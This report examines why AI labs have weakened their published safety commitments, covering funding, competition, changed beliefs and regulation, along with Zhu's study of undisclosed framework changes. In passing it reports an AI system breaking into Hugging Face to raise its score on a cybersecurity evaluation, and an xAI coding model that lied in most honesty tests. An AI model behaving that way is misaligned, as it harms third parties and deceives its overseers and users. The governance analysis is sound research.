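# How to tell why AI labs weaken their safety commitments: money, competition or changed beliefs

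## What labs have reversed and how the reversals are explained

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. From 2023 on, most of these companies published promises about how they would handle the dangers of their models, and several have since loosened those promises. A change counts as a safety reversal if it lets a lab do something its earlier safety policy or practice ruled out, or if it drops a check the lab had promised. Observers disagree about what causes these reversals, and some say the labs had committed to little in the first place.

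### What the labs spend and where they get it

To train a model, a lab runs a very large amount of text and other data through it on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Most of the cost is chips and people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found in its 2024 study *Rising costs training frontier AI models* that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, research staff 29–49%, and energy the small remainder. The study also found that the cost of a frontier training run was growing 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold.

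The whole effort of training a model costs billions of dollars, though probably no single run has cost that much yet. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run on the chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Such estimates include only part of the chips' price, in proportion to how much of their working life the run uses up. Somebody still has to buy the chips, house them, pay for the experiments before the final run and serve customers afterward. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Amazon's data center at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, cost about $35 billion according to Epoch AI.

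Most labs raise this money in more than one way. A private company can hold a funding round, in which it sells new shares to investors at an agreed valuation. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a recent one. A round can attract less interest than a lab expects. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped in September for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered both figures when investors showed less interest than it expected.

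Computing suppliers are another source, since a lab can rent computing capacity it cannot afford to buy. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces several of these deals through company filings. In one, Anthropic pays SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI, $1.25 billion a month for data-center capacity until May 2029. Either side can cancel on ninety days' notice.

Google DeepMind is the standard example of a self-financed lab because its parent company makes large profits. Self-financing is a matter of degree, though. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions that Google has also announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

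Finally, a lab can sell shares to the public after filing a document called an S-1 with the US securities regulator. Anthropic did so in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June.

Capital need is a lab's dependence on outsiders to keep building frontier models. Anthropic's need comes from what it has promised to pay later, so its cash on hand is a poor measure of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports from an amended filing that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. The spending through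 2030 averages over $100 billion a year, while revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year.

### Safety frameworks and how labs have loosened them

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google and xAI have their own versions. Anthropic (2026) describes the basic design as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the lab must add stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. The original RSP implied a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready.

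The lab writes its own safety framework, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the developers still decide most of what it contains.

Reversals come in three kinds:

- Labs have relaxed their rules on use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that companies which once broadly prohibited military work now seek it, among them Google, which dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons.
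- Labs have shortened or skipped testing, as OpenAI did when it gave its testers less time. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes how Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system in February 2026 and pointed to safety evaluations of an earlier model. (Google later said that it had run additional evaluations, without publishing them.)
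- Labs have weakened the commitments themselves, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed its pause commitment.

Axios reported that a panel of outside reviewers convened by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and its reviewers largely share its worries, so the grades they give labs deserve some caution. It is easier to check whether a document still contains a commitment to pause than to check a grade.

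### Capital need

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht set out the financial explanation in July 2024, well before most of these changes. They argue that a lab must stay at the frontier to have any influence over AI, because the talent and computing power go there. Only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, very large investors can fund this. These backers will not put billions into a lab that might, for altruistic reasons, decline to release the finished model, and the managers of a listed company might breach their duty to shareholders if they did. If a lab hesitates, its backers can move the computing power elsewhere, and the researchers will follow. Hermle and Leicht conclude that a lab either maximizes profit or gives way to one that does, whatever its founders want.

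Hermle and Leicht's main example is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The nonprofit board had the formal authority to remove him, but Microsoft supplied the computing power and was ready to hire the staff, and Altman was back within days. They drew a prediction about safety frameworks from this, which Gallagher quotes: "RSPs on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient."

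One reader, who disclosed working for an organization that promotes self-governance by AI companies, objected in the comments that if investors and markets punished every costly scruple, every expensive voluntary measure in every industry should collapse, and many do not. The commenter expected Apple to make its supply chain carbon-neutral by 2030 and still lead its market. Investors had also put billions into OpenAI when it capped their profits and into Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, and neither investment looks like single-minded profit seeking. Abandoning a public promise also harms a company, which looks hypocritical to staff and regulators and may face lawsuits if it used the promise to win customers or investors.

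The objection counts against the strong claim that only profit maximizers survive, but less against the weaker claim that dependence on outside money makes a reversal more likely. Apple can afford a green supply chain because it earns far more than it needs, and the commenter accepted that entrenched companies have this freedom. A lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in future bills has much less of it. The commenter also conceded that OpenAI seemed to have quietly altered the terms of its profit cap. The financial explanation that remains is therefore that the more capital a lab needs, the weaker its costly promises should be.

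### Competitive pressure

The labs themselves more often cite competition. Competitive pressure is the disadvantage a lab expects if it is slower or stricter than its competitors, regardless of who funds it. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic gave the press much the same reason, which Firstpost reports as "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

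The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes in labs' safety policies, accepts much of this but is much less forgiving. Writing for the group, Gallagher says that any company that pauses loses ground to companies that won't, and that the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the commercial stakes. On this account, companies that write their own rules and judge their own compliance while racing one another will predictably end up with weak rules, even if nobody is negligent. Gallagher thinks the RSP failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

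Gallagher also cites Hermle and Leicht with approval, and people often treat the two explanations as one. But they differ, because a lab with no outside investors would still lose customers and researchers to a faster rival. Competitive pressure should therefore affect Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic.

People who blame competition also disagree among themselves. Some describe a trap in which every lab would prefer to slow down if the others did too. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its RSP, rejects that view. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the change, he argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, an agreement among willing labs would not be enough to end the competitive pressure.

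### Changed belief

A lab may also loosen a policy because its people have changed their beliefs. It helps to separate new evidence about how large a risk is from a new view about whether a policy reduces it.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were harder to measure against than it had expected. By itself, that finding would support more caution as easily as less. A reversal would be easiest to defend with new evidence of low risk, such as careful tests showing that a model could not help anyone build a weapon, but Anthropic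 did not claim to have such evidence.

Anthropic also argues on strategic grounds that one company may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that the RSP implied for more capable models, such as protecting a model from theft by the best-resourced states. Karnofsky describes the revision primarily as a correction of design flaws. He says that neither a finding that today's systems are dangerous nor a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted it. According to him, the prospect of a self-imposed pause put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he does not think their judgments were unreasonable. He had also come to believe that a company can rarely write a binding promise that will still be wise when it takes effect.

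A change of strategy is harder for an outsider to assess than a change in the evidence, because there may be no new fact to inspect. It can also include the other explanations. For example, the belief that "a pause would only help our rivals" is about both strategy and competition.

### Political pressure, and the view that nothing was reversed

Arguments about money, rivals and sincerity often leave out governments, which can put pressure on labs by failing to regulate. Anthropic lists an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for the change. It had hoped that governments would eventually require all labs to do what it had promised alone. In March 2026 the White House instead recommended overriding state AI laws, and by Gallagher's account it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

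A government can also put direct pressure on a lab, because it is a large customer and can punish a supplier whose rules it dislikes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic named the Pentagon among the risks it disclosed to investors. Such pressure seems most relevant to relaxed rules on military use. It is a poor explanation for a skipped safety test, because a lab can skip a test without any official asking it to.

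The remaining view, held by both defenders and critics of the labs, is that the commitments never bound anyone. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and that Anthropic had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic calls the policy a living document. Hermle and Leicht had earlier criticized frameworks on similar grounds, arguing that a framework describes internal management and is valid only for as long as the leadership likes.

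The wording partly supports this view. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which the system of safety levels "implicitly" requires a temporary pause. But people took the policy as a binding commitment, and Anthropic's staff encouraged them to. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had said that the RSP bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a summary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

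Withdrawing a safety commitment counts as a reversal even if the lab was always free to revise it. Anthropic's policy ruled out certain conduct before February 2026 and no longer did afterward, so it meets that definition. The freedom to revise does matter when looking for a cause, though. If a commitment was easy to drop, modest pressure could have been enough to end it, and explaining the change doesn't require evidence that an investor made threats.

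### Why the cause matters

The right remedy depends on the explanation. If labs weaken their commitments because investors have leverage over them, one remedy is to limit investors' control, which Anthropic already does to a considerable extent. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, the shares held mainly by strategic business partners carry no votes, and the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Yet an investor without a vote can still decline to buy shares in the next sale, and a supplier can still give ninety days' notice. Hermle and Leicht expected corporate structures to fail for this sort of reason and concluded that safety should be governed by legislation.

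If competition is the cause, protecting one lab from its investors would do little, and the remedy is rules that bind every lab. Gallagher proposes a system like the one in accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She reports a serious objection from the policy writer Dean Ball, that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to decide now what the best standards are. Political pressure also complicates this remedy, because the government that would have to pass the rules may itself be pushing labs to loosen their own.

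If labs have changed their minds about the risk, better evidence could change their minds again. Such evidence could come from faster and more decisive tests of dangerous capabilities, and from outside reviewers who have the same information as the company. Evidence would have less effect on a changed view of strategy, although Karnofsky allows that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, depending partly on how persuasive the evidence of danger is by then.

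If the commitments were never binding, the obvious step is to give them legal force, but SB 53 does this only for the framework a company files under it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate document for that purpose, less detailed than its RSP, and the RSP stayed voluntary.

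## Establishing what changed and when it was decided

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares versions of Anthropic's pause commitment and shows that the company began loosening it well before February 2026, when most accounts say it ended. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. It kept a narrower promise to pause training until February 2026, when it replaced that with a promise to delay development only if it has a significant lead over competitors. An explanation of the reversal therefore has to cover at least two decisions, made sixteen months apart, which may have different causes.

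For this reason the work of attribution starts with a plain description of what changed, and of when the lab decided on it.

### Comparing versions one commitment at a time

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, counts as a commitment any statement that binds a lab to a practice, however weakly. For each commitment in the old version, the reader finds the passage in the new version that covers the same matter, even if the lab has renumbered or reworded it. The reader then compares the scope of the commitment, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strong the verb is, what the lab discloses, and what follows from a result. A change in any of these is material. Finally, the reader checks the new version for commitments that had no counterpart in the old one.

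The examples below come from Zhu's collection and from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria.

| What changed | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Meta's framework covers models that match or exceed the frontier | It covers models that exceed the frontier |
| Threshold | Google DeepMind: AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Accelerating "from historical rates" |
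| Who must act | xAI commits to having outside experts test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| Strength of the verb | Google DeepMind's safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Disclosure | xAI will notify law enforcement immediately | xAI "may notify" law enforcement |
| Consequence | Meta will not release a model that reaches its high risk threshold | Meta may deploy it once safeguards have reduced the risk |

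Some changes fall under more than one heading. The xAI disclosure example also weakens the verb.

Readers need a fixed ranking of verbs to judge the strength of commitments consistently. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and plain statements of practice ("we test every model") highest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Readers also need a rule for lists. If a lab promises to test for several dangers "including" cyberattacks, dropping cyberattacks from the list narrows the promise, whereas if the lab had introduced them with "for example", the general promise would stand without them.

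A careful comparison also uses saved and dated copies, because developers sometimes replace a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but the change of scope in the table comes from one of these replacements. In the same file, Meta also altered the trigger for withholding a model. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" before and after the replacement would have had different commitments.

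### Commitments that move, and practice that departs from the text

A commitment that disappears from a framework may have moved elsewhere. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer covers the risk that models will be used to manipulate people's opinions. OpenAI wrote that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. Persuasion is therefore no longer subject to the testing before release and the safeguards above a threshold that the framework requires for the dangers it still tracks.

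Anthropic's security audits are a harder case. Version 2.2 of the RSP described plans for independent checks of the company's risk assessments, sample audits of its security controls and attacks by expert testers. Version 3.0 drops this passage, which Zhu traced to the Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53. The text there is shorter and describes controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Much of the detail is gone, but the law obliges Anthropic to follow the framework. I would record this as a move that lost detail, and leave open whether the protection as a whole became weaker.

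Zhu could compare only the July 2026 version because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier ones. The public record therefore does not show whether the shorter text was already in force when version 3.0 came out.

A lab can also change the text of its commitments without changing what it does. OpenAI removed the risk levels "low" and "medium" in 2025, saying they had played no part in its work. If that is accurate, the removal did not change OpenAI's practice.

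Outsiders usually cannot check such a statement. Two of the labs that Stelling and colleagues studied, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the research, and both made some commitments vaguer or more discretionary. The researchers note that a lab might simplify its public text while making its internal process stricter, or do the reverse, and that some of the original commitments may have been poorly calibrated. They conclude that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening. For example, Google DeepMind may have deleted "2x" because it found that nobody could measure a doubling reliably, or because it wanted more leeway as its models approached one, and the two texts fit both explanations equally well.

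In the opposite case, a company changes its practice but not the text of its policy, and a comparison of documents will miss the change. The Midas Project looks for such cases on its Watchtower dashboard, where it also logs edits to companies' policies, including unannounced ones. The dashboard helps find cases, but it has no defined measure of how common they are.

In one of its cases, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI kept the numerical threshold in its December 2025 framework and replaced it with a general criterion only in June 2026. Someone who looked only at the policy's text would date the loosening about ten months too late.

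In another case, the parties disagree about what the text meant. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework this classification required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that can also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. The framework's description of the cybersecurity risk does mention long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI some support. But the list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The critics have the better reading of the text, though OpenAI may have drafted the rule badly.

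Often there is no public evidence of what a lab does in practice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made from 2023 on, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Eleven scored zero on protecting their models from theft. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and a company might have good security reasons for publishing none. The paper also notes that companies often remove old documents or bury them deep in their websites. An accusation that a lab has quietly changed its practice is therefore strongest when it rests on evidence with a clear date, such as a release or a published test score.

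### What labs leave out of their own accounts

When a lab revises its framework, it usually publishes a changelog or a blog post about the revision. Zhu's study measures how much a reader would miss by relying on these.

Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks of all twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of their consecutive versions. xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the lab's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

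For 118 of the changes, or 30%, the account omitted the change entirely. For another 134, it mentioned the general subject but left out the direction or substance, as when Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in the revision that removed the "2x". Zhu's lenient rate counts only the first group as silent, while the strict rate counts both, or 252 of 392 changes (64%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). These rates depend on how finely one divides a document. If the unit is a whole section, and a section passes if the account identifies at least one change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

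Longer explanations did not clearly help. Anthropic published about 14,000 words on version 3.0 of the RSP, a revision that Stelling and colleagues single out for its extensive public reasoning. Those words explained why Anthropic was changing the policy, but by the strict measure they left 58 of the 86 material changes unidentified. They omitted some changes altogether, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. For five other revisions, Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Zhu traced one of these in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying prose left two unidentified.

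Of 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, and without those mixed cases the share is 70%. The 75% also excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't describe everything the labs did. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to just under half, but that would be too generous to the labs, since a new commitment can be trivial.

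Labs were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict measure, their accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs. By the lenient measure, the shares were almost equal, at 33% and 30%. So labs mention the subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but they are less likely to make clear how it changed. The test for the pooled comparison (p = 0.022) treats each change as independent, but the changes come from only eight revisions, so the result is less certain than the p-value implies.

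The study's most serious weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, helped with the first pass and did all the repeat coding. The coders agreed well on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether a lab had announced a change. On this question, two further Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is more trustworthy. There is also no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

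A lab's failure to announce a weakening is also no better evidence of pressure from investors than of a sincere change of mind. Zhu considers the idea, from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, that specialists in a large organization each see only their own part of what is changing. This could explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they are less complete about weakenings. That pattern better fits organizations that display their rules to outsiders and say less about loosening them. But Zhu declines to infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures they designed.

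### Two changes in OpenAI's 2025 framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, with a changelog of twelve items. None of them covers a footnote about models derived from an existing model. OpenAI can make such a model by distilling the original (training a smaller model to imitate it), fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose) or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run). According to the footnote, if the original did not cross the High threshold, the derived model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe it is significantly more capable.

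Zhu codes this as a silent weakening. In terms of the six checks, the change narrows the scope of the safety process and adds a trigger, a reason to suspect a large gain in capability. The trigger is somewhat circular, because a lab that tests a model less has fewer chances to find such a reason. The word "ordinarily" leaves the final judgment to OpenAI.

Why OpenAI made the change is much less clear, because it gives no reason in the footnote. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI explains that it now releases better models more often and needs tests that can keep up, which would fit a wish to move faster. Spending less effort on derived models would also be reasonable if experience had shown that they rarely become more dangerous. OpenAI may already have been working this way before it wrote the exception down.

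Zhu classifies another change in the same document as announced. A new section allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This changes the consequences of a test result, since the same result can now lead to weaker safeguards depending on what a competitor has done.

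Item 11 of the changelog describes the new section in mild language. OpenAI wrote that it was clarifying its "focus on marginal risk" and outlining how it would maintain "responsible safeguards" if another company released such a system. A reader would probably have to read the section itself to learn that OpenAI could reduce its safeguards. Zhu's coding seems generous here, and the example shows why coders disagree about when an announcement counts as only partial.

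The section shows that OpenAI had competitors in mind, but not that competitive pressure produced the change, because OpenAI also gives a reason based on risk. It argues that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the danger once another company has made the world more dangerous.

### Dating the decision

The date on a framework is normally its publication date. By then someone has drafted the change, the leadership has decided on it and, in some companies, the board has approved it. Staff may begin to act on the new rule before publication or long afterward. A suspected cause has to come before the decision, so these dates need to be recorded separately. A funding round that opened after the decision and closed before publication did not cause the change, although the expectation of it might have.

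Each step in a company's process for approving changes is likely to leave a record of the earlier dates, but the labs do not routinely publish these records. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and a committee of the board can review the decision. At Anthropic, according to the policy text that Stelling and colleagues quote, the board approves changes to the RSP and the company consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

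Without them, the publication date is the latest the lab could have decided to change the text. If the lab used the new rule before publishing it, the first use can give an earlier limit, as with xAI's coding model. The earliest possible date is harder to find, because a lab may republish an old commitment while it is already drafting the replacement, or while it is no longer applying the commitment as outsiders understand it. xAI's December 2025 framework still contained the honesty threshold four months after the company released a model that exceeded it.

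A lab may also first use a new permission long after publishing it, or never use it. OpenAI published its permission to adjust its safeguards in April 2025, but can use it only once a competitor meets the conditions. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so the first use should be easy to date.

One decision can look like two when a lab updates related documents on different dates. Anthropic published version 3.4 of the RSP on 8 July 2026 and revised a threshold in its compliance framework on 24 July to match. Looking for a separate cause of the second change in the intervening sixteen days would be a mistake.

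In most cases, the decision date is best recorded as a range, with the evidence for each end beside it. A single date suggests false precision and makes coincidences with funding rounds or rival releases look more meaningful than they are.

### What the law makes labs explain

California and the European Union both now require some explanation when a lab revises its framework. California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires large developers that make a "material modification" to their framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define a material modification, which leaves developers considerable room to decide when the duty applies.

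The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires somewhat more. Signatories must attach a changelog to every framework update, with a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. They must also give the EU's AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it, so the office should have a date much closer to the internal decision than the public does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying obligations began in August 2025 and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

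Neither regime clearly requires labs to list every commitment that changed. A general line about "less prescriptive" safeguards could satisfy both, so Zhu proposes requiring labs to list each material change and its direction. Labs' accounts don't appear to have become more complete since the California law took effect in January 2026. The strict silent rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law had any effect.

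A legally required justification is still weak evidence of the cause. The lab writes it after deciding, knowing that regulators, customers and investors will read it. A lab that gave in to its investors and a lab that had sincerely changed its mind could publish the same paragraph about better risk management. The Code's examples of when to reassess a framework involve serious incidents, changes in how a lab develops models and changes in risk, so a signatory has little reason to discuss its finances.

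SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it and whether the developer complies with its framework. But the prohibition does not specifically mention the reasons for a revision and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a lab could probably give one true reason and leave out a more important one.

Microsoft's February 2026 revision shows that an accurate justification may explain little. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and it changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog describes the change as an adjustment "to align with regulatory obligations". The California law requires a review at least once a year, but a review every six months would also have met that requirement. The law therefore explains why Microsoft chose twelve months, but not why it wanted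 to do less than it had promised.

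## Why money, competition and belief are hard to separate

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it faced capable rivals and very large future computing bills, and its own tests could no longer rule out dangers from its models. Any of these could have led to the decision, but they were connected. Competition was part of the reason the bills were so large, and improvements in AI models had attracted both rivals and investors.

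A causal diagram helps to keep track of such connections. It consists of arrows, each running from a cause to something it affects. These are the arrows that matter most for a safety reversal:

| From | To | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Capital need | Keeping up with rivals takes more computing, which the lab has to pay for |
| Capital need | Safety reversal | Investors can withhold money, or the lab's leaders expect that they would |
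| Competition | Safety reversal | A stricter lab loses customers and researchers, whoever finances it |
| Growing capabilities | Competition and capital need | Better models attract rivals and investors, and labs order more computing |
| Growing capabilities | Belief | Tests and incidents change people's view of the risk |
| Growing capabilities | Safety reversal | The lab gets closer to the point where its commitment would cost something |
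| Competition and capital need | Belief | People under pressure more easily accept convenient conclusions |
| Belief | Safety reversal | Leaders drop a policy they think is mistaken |

### From competition to investors

Competition creates a need for money because a lab cannot stay near the frontier without enough chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that having enough chips would decide whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek could keep making near-frontier models. Anthropic has described its own position to investors in similar terms. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models automate the research that produces better models, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot do this.

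The lab then turns to investors to pay its computing bills. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* describes a $65 billion funding round, which Anthropic followed within about a week by announcing its public share sale.

How much influence the investors get in return is less clear. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, and its voting rules limit investors' formal control. But investors can influence decisions without voting or even talking to the company's leaders. Leaders who expect to sell shares next year may avoid a policy that the buyers would dislike. This influence leaves no record of a demand, so the absence of such a record is weak evidence that money played no part.

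Competition affects a lab's safety commitments partly by making the lab need more money. Each pressure can also exist without the other. A lab with no outside investors can still lose customers to a faster rival, and a lab with no rivals might still want enormous amounts of computing power.

Money also increases competition over time. When one lab raises money and buys more chips, its rivals need more chips too. Nobody can say in general whether competition or money came first, though it may be possible to say for a particular decision.

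### Growing capabilities as a confounder

A confounder influences both the suspected cause and the outcome, so the two move together even if neither causes the other. The growth of AI capabilities is a good example. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Such progress attracts funding and rivals and produces new evidence about risk, often within the same few months.

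Progress in AI capabilities also makes safety commitments harder to keep. When Anthropic wrote the first RSP in 2023, its models were essentially chat programs. The hardest requirements applied to systems several generations away, so they had little immediate effect on the company. By February 2026, according to Karnofsky in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without a pause, possibly of years, or something equally slow.

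A chart would show Anthropic's fundraising rising as its safety policy loosened, even if investors had no influence on the policy.

Growing capabilities can also push a lab toward caution. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that an AI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI's rivals and investors were presumably much the same as a week earlier, so new evidence, rather than competition or money, seems to have led the lab to pause, at least for a while. But a public security breach also draws the attention of customers and officials, so even here the evidence came with outside pressure.

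A reversal can also coincide with events that have little to do with it. In February 2026, the month Anthropic released its new RSP, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan explains that Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pressure from the Pentagon is not an obvious explanation for the new RSP, because Anthropic kept the restrictions the government objected to and loosened a commitment that the dispute was not about.

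### Three roles for belief

Changed beliefs can be a cause on their own. Leaders may change a policy because they have concluded that it is badly designed, as Karnofsky says happened with the RSP.

Pressure can also produce belief. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for the tendency to reach the conclusion one prefers, often by examining unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. This can happen without anyone lying, but it requires evidence that is open to interpretation and a conclusion that people would lose something by accepting.

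Anthropic's tests were inconclusive, and a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown. This created the pressure on risk assessments that Karnofsky described, which he also felt in judgments about whether the safeguards were on track. Williams and Freund see a similar problem with the old policy's escape clause, which allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. A company that wanted to use the clause would have had an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the overall risk, even if it added a lot.

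Karnofsky treats the pressure to avoid a pause as a reason to change the policy, but the same pressure could have affected the judgment that the policy was a mistake. Anthropic could avoid a pause by concluding either that its models were safe or that the pause commitment was badly designed. Karnofsky's account gives little reason to think that the pressure could have affected only the first conclusion.

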